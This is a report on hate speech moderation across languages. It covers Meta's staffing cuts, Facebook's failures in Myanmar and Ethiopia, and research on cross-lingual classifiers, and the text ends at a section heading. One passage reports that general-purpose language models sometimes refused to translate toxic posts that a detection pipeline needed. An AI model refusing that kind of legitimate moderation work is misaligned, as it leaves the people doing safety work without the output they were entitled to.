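In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech on its platforms. It loosened its rules on debate about immigration, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Meta now allows some posts about immigrants that it would once have removed, so a fall in hate speech removals after that date does not necessarily mean that detection got worse.

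In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta describes "more targeted deployment of automated systems" and progress in reducing mistakes. It introduced a global measure of precision to track that progress, but precision alone doesn't show how much hate speech the company misses.

In May 2026, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, which APC says included people who worked on platform integrity. In June, reports emerged that the company planned to have AI do 90% of its content moderation. Meta relies on outside companies for much of its moderation, so the 8,000 cuts do not show how many moderators were lost. Its staffing in the EU is a better indication. Drecksler (2026), in an e-commerce newsletter, put the number of moderators there at about 5,900 in August, down 23% from about 7,700 in March.

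Meta defends the change by saying that AI can cover far more languages, enough for 98% of people online, though it has not named them. The argument is strongest for languages with few reviewers. A model can check every Latvian post within seconds at any hour, while three reviewers can read only a small share. Using AI also spares people from reading abuse all day, work that APC itself describes as underpaid and traumatic.

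How well this works depends on the model's quality in each language. In 2023, Nicholas and Bhatia described similar promises from Meta, Google and others that multilingual models could detect harmful content in dozens of languages or more. Models have improved much since then, but recent tests still found large differences between languages.

Critics respond that companies have long neglected markets they expect to earn little from. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* (2023), by De Gregorio and Stremlau, focuses on Africa and describes a shortage of both moderators and AI systems there. On this view, companies can easily cut staff who know a small language, and few people at headquarters would notice the resulting mistakes.

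Losing human reviewers could also make the AI worse. Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions and has people check samples of the tools' results. X also trains its AI on cases its moderators have reviewed. If a company dismisses its only reviewers for a language, it loses a source of new examples as slang changes, as well as the people who could tell it when the model starts to fail. It could hire native speakers only for labelling and testing, which would take fewer people than reviewing posts every day.

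The available figures do not show that companies cut local staff first. TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs at risk in Britain, where most posts are in English. Meta's EU reviewer total fell by about 1,800, but Spanish and Portuguese had 5,199 reviewers in 2025, so cuts in those two languages alone could account for the whole drop. Meta's EU reports break the total down by language, so one can check whether Latvian or Estonian lost a larger share of its reviewers than German. Meta publishes no such numbers for Tamil or Swahili.

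## Myanmar and Ethiopia

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, Facebook became a major source of news before the company could reliably detect hate speech in the main local languages. Mass violence followed in both countries. These are the two best-documented cases. Investigators have established that Facebook had too few tools and reviewers and received repeated warnings, but they have not determined how much violence better detection would have prevented.

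### Warnings and reviewers in Myanmar

Only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). A year later, the government opened the phone market to competition. The price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Many people used no other site. They wrote mostly in Burmese, but Facebook's interface, including the form for reporting a post, was at first in English.

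Conflict between Buddhists and Muslims had already turned deadly. In 2012, clashes in Rakhine State between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, killed scores of people and drove 140,000 from their homes. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) lists warnings that Facebook received from that year on, including these:

- **November 2012:** Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a technology organisation in Myanmar, raised hate speech with a Facebook policy director at a conference in Azerbaijan.
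- **November 2013:** Aela Callan, a journalist, urged a Facebook vice-president in California to take the problem seriously.
- **March 2014:** Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, described dehumanising posts and doctored photos to Facebook employees on a call.
- **July 2014:** A false rumour on Facebook about the rape of a Buddhist woman by Muslims set off riots in Mandalay, and two people died. Activists had warned the company in a private Facebook group and heard nothing. When the government blocked Facebook and Schissler asked about the block, the company answered at once.
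- **March 2015:** An employee at Facebook's headquarters asked Schissler whether the platform could contribute to a genocide. Schissler said it could.
- **May 2015:** David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told staff that Facebook might play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

These accounts come largely from the people who gave the warnings. Facebook's policy director for Asia Pacific later conceded to Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond".

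Reuters pieced together the early number of Burmese-speaking reviewers from staff messages and interviews. The later figures come from Facebook's own publications, *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) and Facebook (2018).

| | Active users | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Share of removed hate speech that Facebook found itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 1 | – |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | about 4 | – |
| October–December 2017 | – | never disclosed | 13% |
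| April–June 2018 | 18 million | over 60 | 52% |
| July–September 2018 | – | – | 63% |

In Myanmar, Facebook had about 1.8 million users per reviewer in 2015 and 300,000 in mid-2018. The 2018 ratio is slightly better than Facebook's ratio for Latvian in 2025, but Latvia was not at risk of mass killing. The figures for 2018 conflict. According to a book cited by Amnesty, Facebook had five Burmese speakers in April, but the company counted more than 60 two months later.

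Facebook's contractor in Manila had no Burmese speakers at first. One former reviewer there told Reuters that when the team couldn't understand a post, they said so and left Facebook to deal with it.

The last column of the table shows that in late 2017 Facebook depended on other people's reports for 87% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar. The column does not measure recall, because it leaves out hate speech that nobody found. A rise in its share does not prove that decisions improved, either. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Yangon, told Frontier Myanmar in *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* that moderation errors had visibly increased in the third quarter of 2018, when the share was highest.

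### Why software could not read Burmese posts

Unicode, the international standard for storing text as numbers, gives each character its own number. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a rival system, according to Su. Zawgyi uses the same range of numbers as Unicode but assigns many of them to different characters.

Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, in slides about Google's search engine, give a search for the country's name in both systems. These are the code points for the word "Myanmar":

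| System | Code points, in the order stored |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019, 103C, 1014, 103A, 1019, 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B, 1019, 1014, 1039, 1019, 102C |

The Unicode and Zawgyi versions look the same on a phone with the matching font. Unicode stores the consonant *m* (1019) first and then a sign for *r* (103C). Zawgyi stores the *r* sign first and gives it the number 103B, which in Unicode stands for a different sign. Zawgyi also allows some vowels to be stored before or after the consonant with no visible difference, so one word can have several stored spellings.

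A word list that contains only the Unicode spelling of a slur would therefore miss most uses of it. A classifier has a similar problem, because it learns from sequences of code points. If its training examples mix the two systems, it has to learn each insult at least twice, with fewer examples of each version. If they are all in one system, it can't reliably classify posts in the other.

The clash between the Zawgyi and Unicode encodings made it harder for Facebook to detect hate speech automatically in Myanmar. It also reduced the number of user reports, because people with Zawgyi phones could not properly read help pages or instructions written in Unicode.

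Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, published in 2019, describes how the company converts Zawgyi posts to Unicode before they reach the hate speech classifiers. A model first estimates from the sequence of code points whether the writer used a Zawgyi or a Unicode keyboard. Facebook trained the model on public posts whose encoding it already knew. The estimate is less reliable for short comments, which offer fewer clues. Facebook added the conversion step around autumn 2018, using a free library from Google.

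Encoding was only part of the problem. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook itself detected had already risen from 13% to 52% before it adopted the new converter. Facebook credited investment in detection technology and staff. It had also been using an older, less accurate converter, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from converting text and how much from better classifiers and more reviewers. Conversion makes text readable to a classifier, but people still have to label examples of Burmese insults to train it.

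Machine translation into English did not solve this problem. In 2018, Reuters found a post that used a slur in calling for the killing of every Muslim in Myanmar. Facebook's translation feature translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook replied that it used a different system to detect hate speech, though one official admitted that this system also struggled with Burmese script.

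### The violence of 2017 and Facebook's response

On August 25, 2017, Rohingya militants attacked government forces in Rakhine State. The army responded by killing thousands of Rohingya, raping women and girls, and burning hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by a UN investigative body, covers 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. It concludes that coordinated campaigns to dehumanise the Rohingya were part of the setting for the army's attacks. Facebook did not remove the pages until August 2018. Amnesty cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that hundreds of soldiers had spread abuse through fake accounts and celebrity pages that they ran. On September 1, 2017, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that "our country has no Rohingya race".

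The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) called the role of social media significant and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". The mission itself reported a post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and commenters wanted the defender killed. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The mission got the post removed several weeks later through a contact at the company, but months afterwards it still found at least 16 copies.

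Su admitted in August 2018 that Facebook had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate". By then the company had banned several nationalist monks and organisations, and it planned to have at least 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of the year. It also began to remove false news that could lead to imminent violence. Later that month it banned Min Aung Hlaing.

Facebook also hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* recommended, among other things, that the company support the move to Unicode and provide evidence to any international investigation. When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Critics objected that BSR had not examined how Facebook's ranking software promoted hate.

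Detection remained unreliable after these changes. In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN mission's reports and submitted them to Facebook as Burmese-language adverts. Facebook approved all eight. The test was small, but the examples were already public and openly hateful, so a working Burmese classifier should have caught most of them.

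### Ethiopia and the killing of Meareg Amare

Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya are among Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages. The internal documents that Haugen disclosed indicated that Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo in 2020. The company said in 2021 that it had added automatic detection for both.

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. Nearly a year earlier, David Kaye, a UN expert on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to give Ethiopian civil society groups a rapid way to report dangerous posts. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts because removals could have lowered its measures of user engagement.

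Facebook had trusted partners in Ethiopia, local groups that it relied on to point out harmful posts. Some of them complained that the company was complacent about their reports. One partner said staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with people who have local knowledge.

In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in the city of Bahir Dar, as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that this accusation was false and that users also published his university department and home address. Commenters called him a snake and a threat to the Amhara, one of Ethiopia's largest ethnic groups, and some urged others to act quickly. On November 3, about three weeks after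 the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down and that the company did nothing (Karmi, 2026, *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world*). Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) concludes that Meta contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans through its algorithms and business model, and that it repeated many of its mistakes from Myanmar.

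A missing classifier may not explain why these posts stayed up. They addressed Amhara readers, so they were probably in Amharic, and Facebook may already have had an Amharic tool by then. A classifier might also have flagged the comments but missed the original accusation. Someone who knew about the war would have seen at once that it was dangerous to falsely claim that a named person supports an armed group and then give an address, but such a post need not contain a slur or a general attack on Tigrayans.

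### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on December 14, 2022. His fellow petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty. Facebook posts had falsely accused Tekle of being an agent of the Tigrayan party, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. The petitioners argue that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war.

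Meta tried to stop the case, arguing that Kenyan law does not apply to it because it is not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in United States courts. The High Court held that it had jurisdiction because the contractor Sama was reviewing Facebook content in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped this work in March 2023. The court also found that the case raised important questions about fundamental rights and qualified for a special bench of judges.

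The court scheduled a hearing for November 12, 2026 on whether the petitioners could add new evidence, which Meta opposes. Nearly four years after they filed the case, the court had not heard their main claims. Gathimba reports that the truce in Tigray had meanwhile collapsed, so the way Facebook handles posts in Ethiopian languages again affects people in a war.

Because the petition is mainly about amplification, a trial would probably reveal more about how Meta ranks posts than about its classifiers. The court would also decide whether Meta is legally responsible, without needing to estimate how many attacks a better tool would have prevented.

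### How much violence a classifier could have prevented

The case reports are strong evidence that harm was foreseeable, since they rest partly on dated meetings, messages and Facebook's admissions. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened with better tools, because Facebook had no good Burmese classifier in 2017 and there is no comparable case in which it had one.

The investigators differ on how strongly they link Facebook to the violence in Myanmar. In its detailed findings, which Amnesty quotes, the UN mission had "no doubt" that hate speech had raised tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. It called the link between hate speech and attacks "more than circumstantial", but asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm "is not fully understood". Amnesty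 concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses. None of them estimated how many attacks would not have happened without Facebook.

Amnesty cites a study of the Rwandan genocide that comes closer to such an estimate. Killings were 65% to 77% higher in villages that could receive a hate radio station than in those that could not. A similar study of Myanmar would need to compare areas that differed in their access to Facebook but were otherwise alike. Even then, it would measure the effect of Facebook as a whole. The effect of a classifier would have been smaller, because it would have removed only some of the hate.

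A Burmese hate speech classifier might have made little difference in Myanmar. An internal Meta document from July 2019 estimated that the company acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. If a classifier had only brought Myanmar up to that level, nearly all the hate speech there would have stayed up.

The army could also organise its attacks without Facebook. Better moderation would more plausibly have affected violence by civilians and public support for the campaign. Rio thinks it is difficult to tie the events of 2017 to particular posts, but argues that years of propaganda on Facebook helped persuade people that the army's use of force was justified.

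People had already reported many of the posts, so Facebook did not need software to find them. One Rohingya educator told Amnesty of more than 100 reports since 2014, none of which led to action. In June 2017, Facebook staff told Rio that reviews took six hours on average. Rio's team tested this and found most reported posts waited more than 48 hours, if anyone reviewed them at all. More Burmese-speaking reviewers with clear instructions could have helped with these reports years before a good classifier was available.

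Reviewers alone would still not have been enough. Another Rohingya user asked Amnesty how anyone could report so many pages. Facebook also needed automatic detection to find posts that nobody had reported and copies of posts it had already removed.

Amnesty mainly argues that removing posts cannot solve the problem while Facebook's ranking software promotes them. Much of its evidence comes from internal documents about Facebook in general, such as 2016 research that found that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. It also has evidence from Myanmar, where Facebook released stickers with peaceful messages after the 2014 riots for people to post under hateful content. An activist who promoted the stickers said that the ranking software counted each one as engagement and showed the hateful posts to more people.

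Facebook also paid publishers through a programme called Instant Articles, which rewarded clicks and views. In 2015, before the programme reached Myanmar, established news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there. By 2017 they ran two, and by 2018 none. According to Rio, the clickbait sites that replaced them often spread false stories about Muslims, and some of their owners cared only about money.

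Platforms can use a classifier's score to show a post to fewer people as well as to remove it. Without a reliable score for Burmese, Facebook's ranking software could measure a post's popularity but not detect whether it was hateful. Facebook could have limited the damage in other ways. For example, restricting how far any post could spread during a crisis would have required no language technology, though it would also have slowed harmless posts and warnings.

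The poor handling of reports has the most direct evidence of these failures, since people can name the posts, the dates and Facebook's answers. The evidence on ranking is plausible but harder for outsiders to check. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, the company pointed to its large investments since then and declined to discuss the earlier period because of ongoing lawsuits.

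### Tools for these languages now

Google's free library for recognising and converting Zawgyi has made Burmese text easier to process, and AfriHate includes labelled tweets in the three Ethiopian languages. Commercial services offer little help, since Perspective supports none of the four languages and Microsoft did not train or test its service in any of them. Meta does not publish its classifiers' error rates for any of the four.

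Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a recent outside test of Facebook's moderation. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group collected 232 hateful Facebook posts, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. After a month, 132 (57%) had disappeared. The group then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook removed three, and another 13 after appeals, which left 84 of the original 232 posts (36%) online.

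Users may have reported or deleted some of the posts themselves, so the 57% does not measure the performance of Facebook's classifier. The group found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so they do not represent all hate speech in Burmese. The group also left out the most dangerous posts, which it reported immediately. Only about 1% of the posts it sampled called for imminent violence. Most mocked people's identity or accused a whole group of crimes, which is harder for software to recognise.

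Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered eight. Some of the rejections may have been correct under Facebook's own rules, since the group judged the posts by international human rights standards. But the rejections also came at regular intervals, so the group suspected that Facebook closed some reports automatically when a deadline passed. Rio had noticed something similar in 2017, when many replies arrived within minutes of the 48-hour mark.

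## Experiments in training on one language and detecting hate in another

Labelling thousands of posts takes too long once a conflict has begun, as it had in Myanmar in 2017 and in Ethiopia in 2020. Cross-lingual transfer is a quicker method, in which a classifier trained on labelled posts in one language, often English, is run on posts in another. It works well for some pairs of languages and badly for others, and adding even a few dozen labelled posts in the second language can improve the results considerably.

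### Why transfer can work

A multilingual model turns each post into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Pretraining on many languages tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together, whatever language they are in. An English sentence that calls immigrants vermin therefore ends up near its Italian translation. Fine-tuning on labelled English posts draws a boundary between hateful and harmless ones. The Italian sentence will usually fall on the same side of this boundary as the English one, even though the classifier was not trained on any labelled Italian posts.

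Earlier systems linked languages through single words. In *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection*, Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on cross-lingual word embeddings, which give a word and its translation similar vectors. Models such as mBERT and XLM-R also use the rest of the sentence.

Transfer can fail for two reasons. If the model was pretrained on little text in a language, it may place that language's sentences in the wrong part of the space. The model may also place a sentence correctly by its literal meaning when people use the words to mean something else.

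### Taboo words that do not carry over

*Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) tested mBERT on English, Italian and Spanish tweets, with separate datasets for hate against women and hate against immigrants. For hate against women, a classifier trained on Italian had a macro F1 of 0.81 on Italian tweets. On the same tweets, a classifier trained on English scored 0.45 and one trained on Spanish scored 0.34.

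The main cause of the errors was swearing. In one harmless Italian tweet, the writer asked how the hell anyone could break a washing machine and added "porca puttana", literally "pig whore", a general exclamation in Italian. A classifier trained on English and Spanish interpreted the phrase literally and labelled the tweet misogynistic. Of the 1,000 Italian test tweets, 294 contained this phrase or a similar one. The classifier trained on English and Spanish labelled 9 of these correctly, and the one trained on Italian labelled 291.

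Removing these phrases from the data raised the score of the English-trained classifier on Italian from 0.45 to 0.66. Adding 1% of the Italian training set, or 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data raised the score from 0.44 to 0.66. The phrases were so common in the test partly because the makers of the dataset had searched for keywords. They are rarer in ordinary traffic, but hate is rarer there too, so false alarms of this kind could still outnumber correct flags.

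Hate against immigrants seemed to transfer better. On Spanish tweets, an English-trained classifier scored 0.63, the same as a Spanish-trained one. But the datasets differed in size, and some training tweets were unlike the test tweets. In *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022) cut every dataset to 2,591 tweets and split each one again at random. The Spanish-trained classifier then scored 0.81 and the English-trained one 0.49, so the earlier tie had come from a weak Spanish result.

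Montariol and colleagues also tried XLM-T, a model with extra pretraining on 200 million tweets. It raised the English-trained classifier's score on Italian tweets about women from 0.43 to 0.61, but the score on Spanish tweets about immigrants stayed at 0.49. Training on other tasks that had labels in all three languages helped more generally. Learning to recognise sentiment and names improved transfer, while learning grammar had mixed effects.

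*Zero-shot Cross-lingual Content Filtering* (Pelicon, Shekhar and colleagues, 2021) found that classifiers trained on English generalised well to several other languages, though they performed worse than classifiers trained on the target language.

### How many local posts a classifier needs

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how much local data it takes to close that gap. They trained classifiers on Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish posts, using 12 sample sizes from 10 to 2,000 posts. Because results from a small sample can depend on which posts it includes, they drew ten samples of each size and averaged the results. They also tested whether training first on 20,000 English posts helped.

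The table shows macro F1 for XLM-T when it was trained only on local posts and when it was trained on English posts first. Annotators wrote the English posts to be hard to classify.

| | 20 local posts | 200 | 2,000 | English, then 20 local posts | English, then 200 | English, then 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
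| Italian | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

With only 20 local posts, training on English first raised macro F1 by 0.05 to 0.23. In Portuguese, 100 local posts after English training worked as well as 300 without it. By 2,000 local posts, the advantage had disappeared in every language except Hindi and Spanish, and in Spanish it was only 0.01.

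The researchers summarise the curve with a formula, in which *N* is the number of local posts:

macro F1 = *a* + *b* ln *N*

Under this formula, every doubling of *N* adds the same number of points, which is 5.5 for a model pretrained only on Spanish. The formula fits well overall but overstates the value of large datasets. For this model, going from 100 to 200 posts added 6 points, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 added only 1.

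These figures don't include all the labelled posts. For every language except Arabic, which had less data, the team set aside 2,000 labelled posts for testing and another 500 for choosing the best version of each classifier. A team that trained on 200 posts and set aside the same number for these checks would have to label 2,700 in total.

More local data can also make a classifier worse at recognising hate in general. Röttger and colleagues tested every classifier on Multilingual HateCheck, a set of about 3,000 hand-written sentences per language covering seven target groups. After training on English data and ten local posts, XLM-T scored 0.62 in Hindi and 0.67 in Arabic. With 2,000 local posts, those scores fell to 0.33 and 0.31, not far above the 0.23 of a program that never flags anything. XLM-T's scores on test posts from the local datasets rose, however.

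The local datasets were narrow. The Hindi posts came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic posts came from keyword searches about hate between Islamic sects. The classifiers apparently learned to ignore other kinds of hate. HateCheck probably gives the English training data some advantage, since people wrote the examples in both by hand to be hard to classify. Even so, the result is a good reason to label a small, varied set of posts before paying for thousands from a single search.

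In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) looked for an alternative to training on English data. They started from models trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, which can be used to check whether a post supports a statement such as "this text is hateful". In five languages, this approach worked much better than training directly on a few posts in the target language. It beat training on English data only where that data did not match the kind of posts in the test.

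### Fourteen languages in every combination

English is the usual training language because it has the most data, but another language may work better. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a separate classifier on each of 14 languages and tested each one on all 14, for 196 combinations. They used LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and repeated the experiments with two smaller Gemma models from Google. Eight of the languages had about 9,000 training posts each, roughly half of them hateful. Persian had the fewest, with 2,060.

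Classifiers usually did best in the language they were trained on, with macro F1 between 0.75 and 0.96. Scores in other languages ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85. From these scores, the researchers picked out five groups of languages that transferred well among themselves:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

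A classifier trained on Urdu scored as well on Hindi as one trained on Hindi (0.85), and as well on Bengali as one trained on Bengali (0.79). The Urdu posts are in Latin letters, so the classifier was not simply matching spellings. A classifier trained on Indonesian also scored as well on Malay as one trained on Malay (0.78).

The paper's figures do not support its claim that Arabic- and Indonesian-trained classifiers beat the Persian-trained one on Persian. With LLaMA, the Arabic- and Persian-trained classifiers both scored 0.80, and the Indonesian-trained one scored 0.79. With the two Gemma models, the Persian-trained classifier was ahead by 2 and 7 points. With LLaMA, training on about 9,000 Arabic posts therefore worked roughly as well as training on 2,060 Persian ones.

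The researchers then trained on several languages at once. They pooled either all the training data, 2,000 posts from each language, or only the data from languages in the same group, though Turkish belongs to no group.

| | Own language only | All 14 pooled | All 14, equal shares | Own group pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Bengali | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
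| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Indonesian | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Korean | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Malay | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Persian | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Turkish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |
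| Urdu | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Pooling the training data from all the languages lowered the scores for Persian and Malay by 16 points each, for Bengali by 13 and for Hindi by 12, but raised those for the European languages. Unequal amounts of data explain only part of this. A pool with equal amounts from each language contained nearly all the Persian training posts, yet the Persian score was still 13 points lower than when the model trained on those posts alone. The other languages must have interfered with what the model learned from the Persian posts. In the Gemma experiments, pooling all the data also lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 12 to 14 points.

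Pooling within a group helped every language except Korean, by about 3 points on average. The team chose the groups using the same test results it then tried to improve, which makes the gains less certain. The Persian test set has only 230 posts, so its 3-point gain is about seven posts and could be due to chance.

To check the groups, Bokaei and colleagues left out one language at a time and trained a classifier on the rest of its group. The classifier trained without Persian posts scored 0.83 on Persian, higher than the 0.80 of one trained only on Persian posts. This would be very good news for languages without datasets, but the check has problems, including a jump in the Arabic score so large that it needs replication. A classifier trained on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian scored 0.93 on Arabic, although one trained on Persian alone had scored only 0.63 and, in the Gemma experiments, training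 on any one of the three had given at most 0.71.

The check also uses lower comparison scores for Hindi and Bengali than the main experiment does. The classifier scored 0.83 on Hindi and 0.73 on Bengali when trained on the other languages in the group. The paper counts these as gains over 0.80 and 0.70, but they are below the main experiment's scores of 0.85 and 0.79.

### Which languages help each other

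Bokaei and colleagues tested three possible reasons why some pairs transfer better than others. They used a database of features such as grammar and ancestry to measure how similar two languages are. They also compared the years in which the posts were written and the number of hateful training posts. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the transfer score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs fall in the same order on both, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

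| | Rank correlation with transfer score |
|---|---|
| Linguistic similarity | 0.46 |
| Overlap in years | 0.35 |
| Difference in dataset size | −0.19 |

Linguistic similarity was the best predictor of rank, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. For example, training on Indonesian worked well for detecting hate in Persian, although the two languages are unrelated. The 182 pairs come from only 14 datasets, so the correlations are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent.

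Some of the good transfer among English, French, German and Spanish may come from similarities between the datasets rather than between the languages. The posts in all four languages come from collections that Tonneau and colleagues assembled, and they cover the same years. Separating the two effects would require several independent datasets in each language.

The researchers also read posts that some classifiers got right and others got wrong. Classifiers could detect openly violent hate even across distant languages. For example, a Persian-trained classifier detected a French post that wished death on a "filthy race". They were worse at detecting hate expressed through sarcasm or historical allusions. An Urdu-trained classifier often missed sarcastic hate in Bengali, and a Spanish-trained one missed a Chinese post that blamed a woman's family for an emperor's ruin. A Korean-trained classifier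 did much better on Chinese posts of this kind. The researchers think this may reflect shared culture, but they did not measure cultural similarity.

All these scores come from test sets in which 30% to 63% of the posts are hateful, which makes a classifier look better than it would in practice. A classifier that labels 83% of hateful posts and 83% of harmless posts correctly would have a macro F1 of 0.83 on a balanced test. On Twitter, where about 0.29% of posts are hateful, only 1.4% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. If it labeled 80% of each kind correctly, 1.2% would be, so a moderator would hardly notice the gain from pooling related languages.

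None of these experiments covers a language without labelled data, because testing a classifier requires labelled posts. For such a language, a team could train on a similar one and hope the pattern holds, but it would not know how many posts the classifier missed. None of the 14 languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

### Translating posts into English

Before multilingual models, researchers usually relied on machine translation to transfer a classifier from English to another language. They could translate each new post into English and use an English classifier, or translate English training data into the other language and train a classifier on it.

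In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested translating posts before classifying them. They used four translation systems and datasets in 17 languages, some for hate speech and some for toxicity. They measured the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic post a higher score than a random harmless one, which does not depend on how common toxic posts are.

Translating posts before classifying them worked better than classifying the originals in 13 of 16 languages when the available classifiers were trained on a different kind of data from the test posts, such as video comments instead of tweets. When the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, translation did better in only three of seven languages. The first comparison somewhat favours translation, because the team compared the best result from each approach and translation had more combinations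 to choose from. When the team used the same classifier for both, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped less for languages with little text online, which are translated less well and have the widest gap in hate speech detection coverage. The researchers measured how much text each language has online using a collection of web pages, which has 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic.

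General-purpose language models also sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, which left the English classifier with nothing to score. Extra training on translation greatly reduced refusals in one model, but it could make detection less accurate in languages with few resources.

### Translating training data into Portuguese and Galician

In *Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection*, Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar (2025) used the second method for European Portuguese and Galician, a language of north-western Spain. They found three suitable datasets in European Portuguese and one in Galician but could not obtain any of them. Instead, they combined ten datasets from Spain, containing 82,233 posts in total, and machine-translated them. They call the translations synthetic data, a term that also covers posts written by a language model.

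Galician has one spelling tradition closer to Spanish and another closer to Portuguese, so the team made two Galician versions, one from the Spanish posts and one from the Portuguese translations. The table shows macro F1 for Nemo, a general-purpose language model that they fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Test posts | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on translations into the test language |
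|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Galician, from Spanish | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Galician, from Portuguese | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Training on Spanish posts worked better than training on English ones, and training on translations worked better still. But the test posts were also machine translations, so they contain the same translation errors as the translated training posts and none of the insults that exist only in Portuguese or Galician. The experiment therefore didn't test detection on posts that people in Portugal or Galicia write themselves. The advantage of Spanish over English may also be overstated, because the test posts were translated from the same collection as the Spanish training posts, while the English posts came from a separate one.

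The translations also keep the Spanish labels. More than a third of the posts come from an offensive-language dataset, and Piot and colleagues count the offensive ones as hate speech. A Galician classifier trained on these posts would learn to flag many insults that don't attack a protected group.

### Borrowing only the most similar posts

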